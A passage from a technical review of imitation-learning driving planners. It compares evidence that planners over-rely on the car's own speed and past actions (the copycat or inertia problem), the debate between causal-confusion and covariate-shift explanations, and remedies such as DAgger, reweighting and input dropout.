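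Average scores can also hide how a planner performs in turns, where cameras matter, because only about 13% of the evaluation data involves turning. When Li and colleagues trained their own simple camera-based planner to recognize the road layout as well, its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. But its collision rate on straight roads rose from 0.40% to 0.91%, and its average path error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. Choosing between the two versions by average score would therefore have meant rejecting the one that was safer in turns.

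### Blank images and false speeds

Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones to find out what it was relying on. It could no longer detect objects, but its average path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. A version with working cameras but no ego status in its planning stage did worse, with an error of 0.72 metres.

They concluded that planning was largely unaffected. That is true of the path error, but collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and boundary crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%. VAD was therefore getting something useful from its cameras that the main score barely reflected.

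Next, they kept the images and changed the speed reading. Halving the reading or raising it by half increased the error to about 3.2 metres, and setting it to zero increased the error to 6.16 metres. With a false reading of 100 metres per second, the planned position after three seconds was wrong by 306 metres, about as far as a car would travel in that time at that speed. *CausalVAD* reports similar sensitivity in a smaller version of VAD.

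Even an ideal planner could look bad in this test, as in the similar test of Alpamayo-1.5. For example, a planner in a car moving at 10 metres per second might look three seconds ahead, brake at 2 metres per second squared whenever the cameras show a reason to, and otherwise hold its speed. Setting its speed reading to zero moves its planned end point by 30 metres. Blanking its cameras moves the end point by 9 metres in frames where the car should brake, and not at all in the others. If one frame in 20 calls for braking, the cameras' average effect is 0.45 metres, so the speed reading seems 67 times as important, even though the planner brakes every time it should.

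A planner that relies heavily on ego status in an open-loop test is at greater risk of latching, but only a closed-loop test can show whether it latches.

Ego status also seemed to affect what Li and colleagues' own planner learned from its images. Without ego status, the planner's internal overhead map typically responded most to the area in front of the car. Adding it made training converge much faster, but the map then responded mainly to the area immediately around the car and often behind it. Li and colleagues suggest that the planner had learned almost nothing useful from the cameras because it could already predict the path well enough without them. The evidence comes from looking at example maps, but it is plausible that an easy input could keep a network from learning to use a harder one in this way.

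### False speeds while the planner is driving

Tang and colleagues blame the design of planners such as VAD, which mix ego status into the overhead map of the scene early on. Their alternative, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One works from a map built without ego status, while the other uses ego status and mostly extrapolates the car's motion. A third network combines their results into one plan.

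Splitting the planner in this way reduced the collision rate on nuScenes from 0.22% to 0.15%, but increased the average path error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres. After Tang and colleagues added training tasks and a better way of combining the branches, the collision rate fell to 0.12% and the path error to 0.47 metres.

They then gave false speeds to both AdaptiveAD and their own retrained version of VAD, on nuScenes and in the closed-loop Bench2Drive simulator. The last two columns give the share of routes each planner completed successfully in Bench2Drive.

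| Speed reading | Path error, VAD | Path error, AdaptiveAD | Driving score, VAD | Driving score, AdaptiveAD | Success, VAD | Success, AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 44.35 | 49.47 | 16.91% | 19.23% |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 14.63 | 19.91 | 3.45% | 5.82% |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 41.22 | 45.81 | 13.18% | 16.44% |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 3.22 m | 2.74 m | 22.78 | 29.88 | 7.27% | 9.54% |
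| 100 m/s | 14.93 m | 5.06 m | 6.14 | 9.42 | 0% | 0% |

AdaptiveAD was designed to depend less on ego status than VAD. It did better than VAD with every false speed, but it also did better with the correct one. Setting the speed to zero multiplied their path errors by nearly the same factor, 8.7 for AdaptiveAD and 9.1 for VAD. With speeds of half and 1.5 times the true value, AdaptiveAD's error grew by a slightly larger factor than VAD's. Its advantage is clearer in closed loop, though still modest, with a zero reading lowering its driving score by 60% and VAD's by 67%.

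The two middle rows of false speeds also show that open-loop error is a poor predictor of driving score. Halving VAD's speed reading and raising it by 50% produced almost the same path error on nuScenes, but halving the reading barely affected the driving score, while raising it cut the score in half.

These rows also provide a rough test for copying. A planner that simply held whatever speed it read would soon stop the car if each reading were half the true speed. A car moving at 8 metres per second would slow to 4, then 2, then 1, assuming it reached each speed before the next reading. With its speed readings halved, VAD kept 93% of its driving score and still completed 13% of its routes, so it can't have been simply holding the speed it read. Something else, presumably the images or the command, must have kept the car moving.

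The zero reading resembles the inertia problem, because the planner always receives the speed of a stopped car. VAD still finished a few routes, so it sometimes pulled away. Tang and colleagues don't report how many of the failures were stalls and how many were crashes. Even if most were stalls, they happened with a false speed reading, so they wouldn't show that VAD latches when the speed is correct.

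### More motion information, worse driving

A better test is to train planners with different information about their own motion, then let them all drive with correct readings. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this on nuPlan, which combines about 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities with a closed-loop simulator. Its planner received a map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images, and planned the next eight seconds.

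They tested each version on 280 simulated scenarios of 15 seconds each. The other road users either replayed their recorded movements or reacted to the car according to a simple driver model. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Information about the car's own motion | Open-loop score | Closed loop, others replayed | Closed loop, others reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion history | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
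| Position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |
| Speed added | 86.42 | 81.32 | 75.75 |
| Acceleration added | 87.71 | 81.76 | 74.51 |
| Steering angle added | 88.45 | 83.32 | 77.52 |

The planner with motion history had the highest open-loop score and by far the lowest closed-loop scores. The planner given only its position and heading had the lowest open-loop score and the highest closed-loop scores, even though its inputs contained no information about how the car was moving, because the coordinates are centred on the car. It also beat the planners with history by a wide margin on a second set of scenarios, chosen because a strong rule-based planner handled them badly.

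Cheng and colleagues suspected that planners could extrapolate from the car's current state even without its history. In one left turn, they changed the steering angle given to the planner from about 9 degrees to about 29, and the planned path went off the road.

The table gives only part of the explanation, because Cheng and colleagues trained these planners with disturbed starting positions to teach them to return to the recorded path. They also report closed-loop scores for planners trained without disturbances, which considerably change how to interpret the table.

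| Information about the car's own motion | Trained without disturbances | Trained with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Motion history | 65.84 | 61.02 |
| Position and heading only | 71.86 | 85.99 |
| Position, heading, speed and acceleration | 80.67 | 81.76 |

(All of these scores are for simulations in which the other road users replay their recorded movements.)

Without disturbances, giving the planner information about speed and acceleration raised its driving score by almost 9 points. Motion history still lowered the score, but only to 6 points below that of the planner with no motion information. The gap was 25 points in the original comparison, mostly because disturbances greatly improved the planner with no motion information but didn't help the one with motion history.

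Cheng and colleagues think the disturbances didn't help the other planners because they mainly erred by extrapolating from their own motion, which practice at returning to the path doesn't correct. This fits the latching explanation. But the disturbances also altered the speed, acceleration and history that those planners received, and the altered values may have been harder to learn from. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, and the composite score doesn't show whether the cars failed by repeating their actions.

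Their remedy, a state dropout encoder, randomly hides the car's speed, acceleration and steering during training. It resembles ChauffeurNet's past-motion dropout, but applies to the car's current state and hides each value separately. The planner has to learn to plan without any one of these values, but can use all of them when it drives.

Dropout raised the closed-loop score of the planner with the full set of state inputs from 83.19 to 86.48 with replayed traffic, and from 74.79 to 80.59 with reacting traffic. On the harder scenarios, the scores rose from 67.57 to 72.68 and from 58.99 to 61.70, respectively. The open-loop score fell slightly on both sets of scenarios, so the planner that drove better again matched the recordings less closely.

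On the ordinary scenarios, this planner scored only about one point higher than the one with no motion information. That gap may be due to chance, because the paper gives two sets of results for the planner without dropout, presumably from separate trainings, and they differ by up to 3 points. Dropout seems to have removed most of the harm from the state inputs without making them very useful. The exception is the harder scenarios with replayed traffic, where the planner with dropout scored 72.68 and the one with no motion information scored 68.44.

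### When information about its own motion helps a planner

Wang and colleagues expected motion history to help planners trained by reinforcement learning, even though it harmed their cloned ones. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this on nuPlan. Its planner receives the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and turning rate, but learns by driving in a simulator instead of predicting recorded actions.

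At each step, the planner earns a reward for staying close to where the recorded human was at that moment, and for moving at a similar speed:

$$r_t = \alpha_3 \exp\left(-\alpha_1 \frac{\delta_t}{\kappa_t + \epsilon}\right) + (1-\alpha_3)\exp\left(-\alpha_2 \,|v_t - v^E_t|\right)$$

$\delta_t$ is the distance between the car and the human's recorded position, $\kappa_t$ is how far the human's car moved in the last step, and $v_t$ and $v^E_t$ are the speeds of the car and the human's car. The constants $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ set the strictness and relative weight of the two terms, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A run ends with a penalty if the car leaves the road, hits something or strays too far from the recording.

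Suppose the human pulls away from a junction at 2 metres per second squared, and the planner stays stopped because its speed is zero. After one second, the planner is a metre behind and 2 metres per second too slow. Both terms of the reward have fallen, and they keep falling while the car stays still. Behaviour cloning never applies this penalty, because the next training example starts from the human's position whatever the planner did.

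Canevaro and colleagues found that ego status improved the planner trained this way but made planners trained by open-loop imitation drive worse. They also cite Diffusion Planner, an earlier planner trained on recordings, whose closed-loop score fell by nearly 10 points when its designers added ego status. This fits the results of Kuefler and colleagues, who found that memory helped policies that learned by driving but mostly did not help those that learned by cloning.

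With replayed traffic, the same network scored 90.38 after closed-loop training and 53.64 after behaviour cloning. With reacting traffic, it scored 86.51 and 32.36. Much of the difference probably has nothing to do with copying, since a planner that practises driving also learns to recover from all kinds of mistakes.

DriveMLP might also need ego status for the simpler reason that, like Cultrera's policy, it sets the controls itself instead of leaving them to a separate controller. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ego status is harmful in itself. The harm seems to depend on whether training ever exposes the planner to the consequences of relying on ego status.

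### Reliance on ego status in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks are harder to pass by extrapolating the car's current motion. NAVSIM scores safety and progress rather than path error, and it excludes most scenes in which holding the current velocity would be good enough. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) used NAVSIM's first version to compare planners that had very different information.

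| Planner | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Hold the current velocity | 20.7 |
| Simple network with ego status only | 66.4 |
| DrivoR without cameras | 72.9 |
| DrivoR with memories instead of cameras | 91.1 |
| DrivoR with cameras | 93.7 |
| Human driver | 94.8 |

In one version of DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, Löwens and colleagues replaced the current camera images with stored features from earlier drives through the same place. The stored features could help the planner recognize the road layout or a crossing, but not the current cars, pedestrians or traffic-light colours. This version still scored only 2.6 points less than the version with cameras.

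Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which the planner with memories stopped for a red light or at a crossing. In most of them, the recorded car was already braking when the test began, so the planner only had to keep braking. In NAVSIM, the planner makes a single plan covering four seconds, so the human driver's reaction at the start can determine much of the correct plan. The planner with memories also drove more cautiously than the one with cameras, which helped it avoid collisions it could not foresee.

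The same substitution caused a much larger drop on Bench2Drive, where the planner has to drive a longer route and its initial ego status doesn't indicate what it should do next. This would make sense if much of the NAVSIM score came from the human driver's earlier decisions. However, the Bench2Drive scenarios also require more interaction with other traffic, which could also explain the larger drop.

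In the comparison of published planners, NAVSIM scores closely matched closed-loop driving scores. This is compatible with the evidence above, because a metric can rank existing planners well even if a planner can score well on it without seeing the current traffic.

Driving models that combine images with language seem to have a similar weakness. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained such models on nuPlan data and found that an agent with no visual input planned almost as well as one with images. The agent's text input could substitute for the images, but this result alone doesn't show how much of the text's value came from information about the car's own motion.

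Cercola and colleagues separated the effects of the inputs to Alpamayo-1.5, the model that brakes too little for stopped cars, and found that its forward motion depends far more on speed history than on the cameras. Uneventful driving could have explained this result, so they repeated the test on 120 clips of roadworks, dense crowds and unusual behaviour by other vehicles. Speed history still had about 12 times the effect of the cameras. The cameras had much more relative influence on sideways movement, which suggests that the model uses them mainly to decide where to go rather than how fast.

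The model's written reasoning had even less effect on its speed. In one simulated test, when a stopped car was turned from facing along the lane to standing across it, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the distance the model planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with text recommending contradictory actions. The planned path stayed the same, though they tried this on only one scene.

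A second model, Senna, outputs actions such as "decelerate" or "stop" instead of a planned path. Cercola and colleagues found that it output a decision to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not there was a stationary vehicle ahead, even though its description of the scene often included the vehicle. Changing the speed reading did change how often it braked.

Of these models, the closed-loop evidence is strongest for Alpamayo-1.5. Besides testing it with a leading car that stops, Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead in 24 reconstructed scenes and let the model keep replanning as it approached. The share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough to stop in time. Like the earlier tests, this one doesn't show that the model was repeating its last action.

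Recorded driving rarely includes this situation. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes for moments when a car was still heading at speed toward a stationary obstacle in its path. They found only a few, because human drivers usually slow down well before then. A planner could fail in all of them and its average score would hardly change.

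## Is the cause a mistaken causal model or a shift in the inputs?

Cloned policies can come to depend on their own past actions, but researchers disagree about why. De Haan and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a policy has mistaken something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. Spencer and colleagues replied in 2021 that the policy fails because its inputs change once it starts driving, not because it has mistaken the cause. The two positions overlap, since de Haan and colleagues also describe the mistake as an effect of changed inputs. The remaining dispute is whether more recordings and a better network could fix the fault, or whether experiments are needed to find out what the expert was responding to.

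### The brake light, and a version of it in games

De Haan and colleagues use their dashboard-lamp example to compare two imaginary networks. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the first brakes only when the brake lamp is already on, while the second responds to pedestrians and drives well. The example illustrates how extra information could make a cloned policy worse.

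Their experiments added the previous action to the inputs of five tasks. Two were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, and Hopper, the one-legged robot that Wen and colleagues later used. In these two, the previous action was one more number in the input, and the comparison version replaced it with random noise. The other three were the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the experimenters drew the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both versions of each policy had the same network design and learned from the same recordings.

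All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action either needed many more recordings to score as well as the others or never scored as well. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had a lower prediction error but also a lower score. The Atari policies that weren't given the previous action could still have inferred some of their own recent movement from the two successive frames they received, but the frames evidently did much less harm.

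The experiments show that giving a policy an explicit copy of its last action can ruin it when it works without one, but not how often ordinary driving inputs have the same effect. De Haan and colleagues took their evidence on that from other groups' work, including the Grand Theft Auto comparison.

### The causal argument and its remedy

Let $X^t$ be the policy's input at time $t$ and $A^t$ the expert's action. Some parts of $X^t$, such as a pedestrian in the road, cause the action, while others, such as the lamp, are nuisances. The previous input and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, affect both kinds of input. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is probably still there, and braking a moment ago switched the lamp on. The lamp therefore predicts further braking in the recordings without causing it. Once the policy is driving, its own actions control the lamp, which may then be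 unrelated to pedestrians.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that a robust policy has to match

$$p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$$

which means what the expert would do if someone set the inputs by hand. For example, switching the lamp on while an expert drives along a clear road would show that the lamp doesn't make the expert brake. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a learner can answer all such questions correctly only if it has identified the right causes.

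Identifying the true causes of an expert's actions from recordings alone is difficult. A standard test checks whether an input still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action, $Z^t$, are known. In MountainCar, the two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance input shared 0.65. Given $Z^t$, all three values fell below 0.03, so the test would have found no causes. The car's current state follows exactly from $Z^t$, so even the true causes add almost no new information.

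They therefore use experiments to test possible causes. They train one network with random parts of the input hidden and give it a list of which parts are hidden. With $n$ parts there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, and the network learns a policy for each. They then either run policies that use different sets and compare the rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree most. A simple linear model estimates how much each part of the input helps, so they don't have to try every set.

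Comparing rewards recovered most of the lost performance in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes and found the true causes. In Pong, the selected inputs captured the ball and paddles but left out the number in the corner. Asking the expert helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

The method needs inputs that separate cleanly into causes and nuisances. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed several quantities, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 with reward comparisons, and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. A street scene would be much harder to separate than a game of Pong, and they acknowledge that they validated the method only in simplified, synthetic settings. Comparing rewards would also require letting some bad policies drive.

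### The reply that nothing is hidden

Spencer and colleagues object that $Z^t$ isn't a confounder in the usual sense, because the recordings include it. By the standard definition, the link between a state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ is free of confounding when

$$P(a_t \mid do(s_t)) = P(a_t \mid s_t)$$

so that watching the expert gives the same answer as an experiment would. They argue that this holds in de Haan's tasks, where the learner can see everything the expert responds to. With unlimited recordings that cover every combination of inputs, plain behaviour cloning would then recover the expert's policy.

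The invented drive makes the argument easier to follow. The 240 steps of each cycle fall into four groups.

| | Driver was cruising | Driver was braking |
|---|---|---|
| Road clear | 199 steps, driver cruises | 1 step, driver cruises |
| Slower car ahead | 1 step, driver brakes | 39 steps, driver brakes |

At 238 steps, copying the last action and watching the road produce the same action. At the other two, only watching the road produces what the driver did. A flexible network with enough steps like those two can learn to watch the road without being told about causes. If it has too few, or can't reliably recognize a slower car, it will rely on its last action and its errors will be concentrated at those steps. Spencer and colleagues attribute the fault to limited data or to "model misspecification", which means that the learner's class of policies doesn't include the expert's.

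The condition that recordings cover every combination is hard to meet in real driving, because a camera view can vary in far more ways than this table. There may be no recording of a car that has stopped for no reason halfway along an empty street, and more hours of competent driving might never produce one. De Haan's case for intervention is therefore stronger here than the reply suggests.

### Plain cloning on the standard tasks

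Spencer and colleagues also reran standard control tasks with 25 expert recordings each. They trained some of the cloned policies with the previous action as an extra input. The table gives average rewards (higher is better).

| Task | Expert | Cloned | Cloned, with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
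| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4515 | 4388 | 4338 |
| Walker2d | 5496 | 5349 | 4451 |
| Ant | 4186 | 3353 | 2919 |
| Hopper | 3554 | 3258 | Not reported |

Plain cloning nearly matched the expert in every environment except Ant, where the results varied widely. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaker results in earlier papers, including de Haan's, to poorer optimization and less suitable networks.

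In the last column, adding the previous action made little difference in most tasks, but in Walker2d it lowered the score from 97% of the expert's to 81%. Scores in Walker2d also varied widely, so the drop could be due to chance. With the previous action added, the rerun covers only one of de Haan's five tasks, MountainCar, and it leaves out the Atari games altogether. The results show that including the previous action doesn't always ruin performance, but they don't overturn most of de Haan's experiments.

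Spencer and colleagues did not test driving or any task in which the learner saw only part of the state. They concluded that the standard tasks are too easy to reproduce the failures people see in real driving. If so, success on these tasks can't show what causes those failures.

### How mistakes add up

The theory behind the covariate-shift account comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$, measured on the states that the expert visits. If each step costs at most 1, the total cost $J$ over $T$ steps satisfies

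$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The policy has about $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with probability $\epsilon$, and a mistake can spoil up to $T$ later steps. (When Spencer and colleagues restate this bound, they measure $\epsilon$ on the learner's own states. This appears to be a slip, because by their own definitions the expected number of disagreements would then be just $T\epsilon$.)

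Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that closely resembles latching. A program learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, and later has to use its own previous output instead. Adding up the probability of a mistake at each step $t$ gives an expected total of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

The total is the same for a policy that should always output "cruise" but instead repeats its last output, except when it switches by accident, with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, it makes an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the mistakes. If every output depended only on the road, the same error rate would produce an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

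DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the method that Ross and colleagues propose for avoiding this growth. It begins with ordinary cloning. The learner then drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action. These examples join the old ones, a new policy learns from all of them, and the process repeats. If $\epsilon$ is now the error on the learner's own states, the bound becomes

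$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

In driving, $u$ depends heavily on the error. If a car brakes for no reason on an empty road, an expert can release the brake at once, so $u$ is small and the cost grows in proportion to $T$. If a car fails to brake until a collision is unavoidable, the expert can't undo the damage, and $u$ may be as large as $T$. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for needless stops than for late braking.

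Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart. Cloning didn't improve as they added laps by a human player, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, each with about one lap of new data, the kart never fell off the track.

Their other game, Super Mario Bros., is a closer parallel to a stalled car. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle instead of jumping over it. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the expert always jumping from further away, and so never showing what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger taught the player to get unstuck. Copying may also have contributed, because the player's inputs included its last six actions as well as the last four images, and Ross and colleagues didn't retrain it without the past actions.

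### Three regimes, and reweighting the recordings

Cloning often works much better than its worst-case bound implies. Spencer and colleagues explain this by dividing imitation problems into three regimes. They use $C$ for the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit all the learner's states? | Extra cost of cloning | What they recommend |
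|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Close to zero | More data and a flexible network |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | At most $TCu\epsilon$ or $T^2\epsilon$, whichever is smaller | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Up to $T^2\epsilon$ | Further labels from the expert |

ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) is a family of methods proposed for the Goldilocks regime. The simplest version runs the current policy in a simulator to see which states it visits. It then gives extra weight to recorded examples from states that the policy visits more often than the expert did, retrains the policy, and repeats. The expert doesn't have to label anything new. Other versions try to match the states that follow each action, either instead of reweighting or in addition to it.

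In the invented drive, for example, the slow-release policy spends 9.1% of its clear-road time braking, whereas the recorded driver was coming out of braking at only one clear-road step in 200, or 0.5%. ALICE would therefore give that step about 18 times its usual weight, which would raise the penalty for failing to release the brake without anyone having to decide whether the last action is a cause.

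If no recording shows a car restarting after a needless stop, reweighting has no such examples to emphasize, and the problem belongs to the hard regime. Spencer and colleagues suspect that the Goldilocks regime is fairly common in practice, but they offer no measurements from driving data. Their reruns also showed no benefit from ALICE, because plain cloning left almost no room for improvement.

### When the expert knows more than the learner

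The reply to de Haan depends on the learner seeing everything that matters to the expert. Spencer and colleagues accept that cloning could fail even with unlimited data if some causes are truly hidden. Swamy and colleagues examined that case in 2022.

In one setting of their five-lever task, the expert pulls the correct lever 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A signal after each pull indicates whether the lever was correct, but the signal is wrong 30% of the time. The learner has to work out the hidden fact $c$, the correct lever, from the history $h_t$ of states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$. A cloned learner in effect uses

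$$p_{\text{off}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c)\prod_{i<t} \pi^E(a_i \mid c, s_i)\,\mathcal{T}(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c)$$

The factor $\mathcal{T}$ accounts for what happened after each action, which here is the signal. The factor $\pi^E$ is the probability that the expert would have taken that action, and it belongs in the formula when the expert was acting but not when the learner was guessing.

If the learner's first pull is wrong and the signal correctly indicates this, the signal alone should multiply the odds of that lever being correct, compared with any other lever, by 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. But the expert is 16 times as likely to pull a lever when it is correct, so a learner that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies the odds by 16. Its confidence in the wrong lever rises from 20% to 63%, then to 92% after a second pull with the same discouraging signal. A learner that leaves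 out $\pi^E$ would drop to 10% after the first pull.

If the signal were wrong only 1% of the time, it would outweigh the misleading evidence from the pull, and the learner would change levers. This helps to explain why Swamy and colleagues found abrupt boundaries between settings where cloning eventually succeeds and settings where it latches. Cloning also succeeded in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, because each pull was then weaker evidence of which lever was correct.

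The driving equivalent might be a pedestrian whom the human driver could see but the car's camera could not. Human drivers usually brake for a reason, so if the car brakes by mistake, its own braking becomes evidence of a pedestrian.

Imperfect vision can have the same effect. In the invented drive, suppose the policy misjudges whether there is a slower car ahead at a random 5% of steps. When the car was just braking and the road looks clear to the policy, the driver in the recordings is still braking 67% of the time. When the car was just cruising and the policy sees a slower car ahead, the driver brakes only 9% of the time. A policy that picks the more likely action will therefore always repeat its last one. Unlimited recordings of the same kind wouldn't change this, because repeating the last action is the best prediction.

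Adding expert labels on the policy's own driving would change what it learns. Suppose that for each recorded cycle, the expert also labels 100 steps at which the policy was braking on a clear road, marking each "release the brake". The chance that "brake" is the right label, given recent braking and a road that looks clear, then falls from 67% to 2%. With the same vision and inputs, the policy now learns to release the brake.

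Swamy and colleagues compared cloning with DAgger on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. In HalfCheetah, the learner could observe only whether it was running above or below the target. In Ant, it learned the target 200 steps into the run. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made the cloned policies worse in both tasks, but didn't cause a sharp decline with DAgger. Each comparison used only four training runs. The results support the theory, but neither task involves driving.

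Both accounts apply in this setting. Swamy and colleagues describe the missing information as an unobserved confounder and its later effect as covariate shift. Nguyen and colleagues saw simulated driving improve after they stopped an expert from reacting to things outside the camera's view, which suggests that hidden information matters for cars too.

### Newer work on hidden causes

Some hidden influences affect the recorded actions without the expert knowing about them. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish these from facts that the expert knows but the recordings omit. They write the recorded action as

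$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t$$

where $u^o_t$ is what only the expert knows and $u^\varepsilon_t$ is noise hidden from everyone. In driving, the noise might be a gust of wind that moves both the car and the steering wheel. If the gust lasts for several steps, the car's recent movements predict the wheel's position for a reason that has nothing to do with the driver's intentions.

Their method uses older history that the current noise can't have affected. If the noise lasts less than $k$ steps, history from at least $k$ steps ago can help separate the driver's intended action from the noise. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument. The method outperformed cloning on a ticket-pricing task and three simulated robots, all with hidden influences that the experimenters added. It did worse when the noise lasted longer, because older history gives weaker evidence about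 the present. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) also uses instruments, and allows a hidden influence to affect any number of consecutive actions instead of the usual two.

Shao and colleagues agree with Spencer on the narrower question, noting that the relevant variables in de Haan's tasks are observed or contained in the observations. But they describe the hazard that makes a driver brake as noise hidden from the expert as well as the imitator. By their own definitions, a hazard the driver sees should count as expert knowledge.

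Using the right inputs doesn't stop mistakes from accumulating. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) built simulated mazes in which hidden wind disturbed both a robot and its compass. The compass predicted the expert's turns in the recordings but misled the learner once the wind changed. Methods that used all the inputs almost never reached the goal. Cloning without the compass achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze that took about 300 steps, and 71.2% in a larger one that took about 700. It achieved only 30.8% with a humanoid robot that needed more than 1,000 steps.

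In the larger maze, the robot at first followed the expert's path, then drifted into places the recordings didn't cover. This suggests that a misleading input and accumulating errors can both cause failures in the same task. The last figure also comes from a different robot that is probably harder to control, so the decline isn't due only to longer runs. Because the misleading input was a compass rather than a past action, the experiment tests the general theory, not latching itself.

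### What can more data from one town decide?

Codevilla and colleagues took the inertia problem as confirmation that causal confusion occurs in realistic driving. Their policies stalled more often when trained on more data from one simulated town, which gives a rough way to compare the two explanations.

If too little data were the only problem, stalling should have become less common with more data. The increase is therefore evidence against the simplest version of Spencer's explanation, at least for these policies. The rest of the explanation could still hold, because more hours of normal expert driving need not show how to restart after a needless stop, just as more good laps didn't help the kart. But if missing examples were the only cause, we would expect stalling to stay about as common, not to increase.

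Causal misidentification has much the same difficulty. If stopped cars nearly always stay stopped in the extra recordings, the false association remains, so there is no reason to expect improvement. Latching could increase if the network learns the association more thoroughly, but de Haan's experiments didn't establish that this happens. Some of the affected policies in those experiments eventually caught up when trained on many more recordings.

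Hidden information explains an increase more naturally. If copying is the best available prediction, more data can bring a policy closer to it. The expert in this study knew the exact positions of cars and pedestrians, while the policy had a single camera image. But the expert also had this advantage in the training town, and nearly all the increase occurred when both the town and the weather were new. Unfamiliar streets and lighting may have made the images harder to interpret, leaving the policy more dependent on its speed reading. Those unfamiliar conditions are also a covariate shift, but the policy's own actions didn't cause it.

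Even if the increase wasn't due to chance, we can't attribute it to a single cause, because only the amount of data changed. A better test would train policies on increasing amounts of data from two experts, one limited to what the policy can see and one with full information, and count stalls in the training town. If more data reduced stalls only with the limited expert, the most likely cause would be information hidden from the policy. If stalls persisted with both experts, missing examples or a network unable to represent the expert would be more plausible.

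Separating de Haan's explanation from Spencer's would require another comparison, between a policy without a speed reading and one that keeps it but learns from reweighted recordings. If reweighting alone ended the stalls, the policy wouldn't need a list of true causes. The closest driving study is by Samsami and colleagues, whose planner selects its inputs with a causal test and reduced inertia by more than 75% compared with other planners. But their planner differed from the others in other ways too, and it didn't receive the car's speed directly, so the study can't show whether selecting causes would stop a policy from relying on a speed reading.

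## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Engineers have tried four ways to stop a policy from repeating its past actions. They can remove inputs that reveal those actions, give some recorded frames more weight in training, change what the network's internal features retain, or train the policy on situations that its own driving produces. Many of these methods help a policy complete more drives. Few studies report stalls and collisions separately, but in those that do, some methods mostly replace one kind of failure with the other.

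### Taking inputs away

Removing the past worked very well for Guo and colleagues' planner. It is riskier for a policy that sets the throttle and brake itself from camera images. In 2021, Wen and colleagues gave one such policy a single image and the car's speed, and it completed 43 of 100 drives in dense CARLA traffic. Without the speed reading, the same design completed 9, its average speed rose from 16 to 35 km/h, and its crashes rose from 48 to 85.

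Hiding the past at random during training, as in past-motion dropout, is a compromise that helped Guo's planner somewhat but did little for camera-based policies in CARLA. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues hid earlier camera frames half the time. Timeouts fell from 36 to 20 per 100 drives, but collisions rose from 30 to 45, so the policy completed hardly any more drives.

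### More weight for the moments of change

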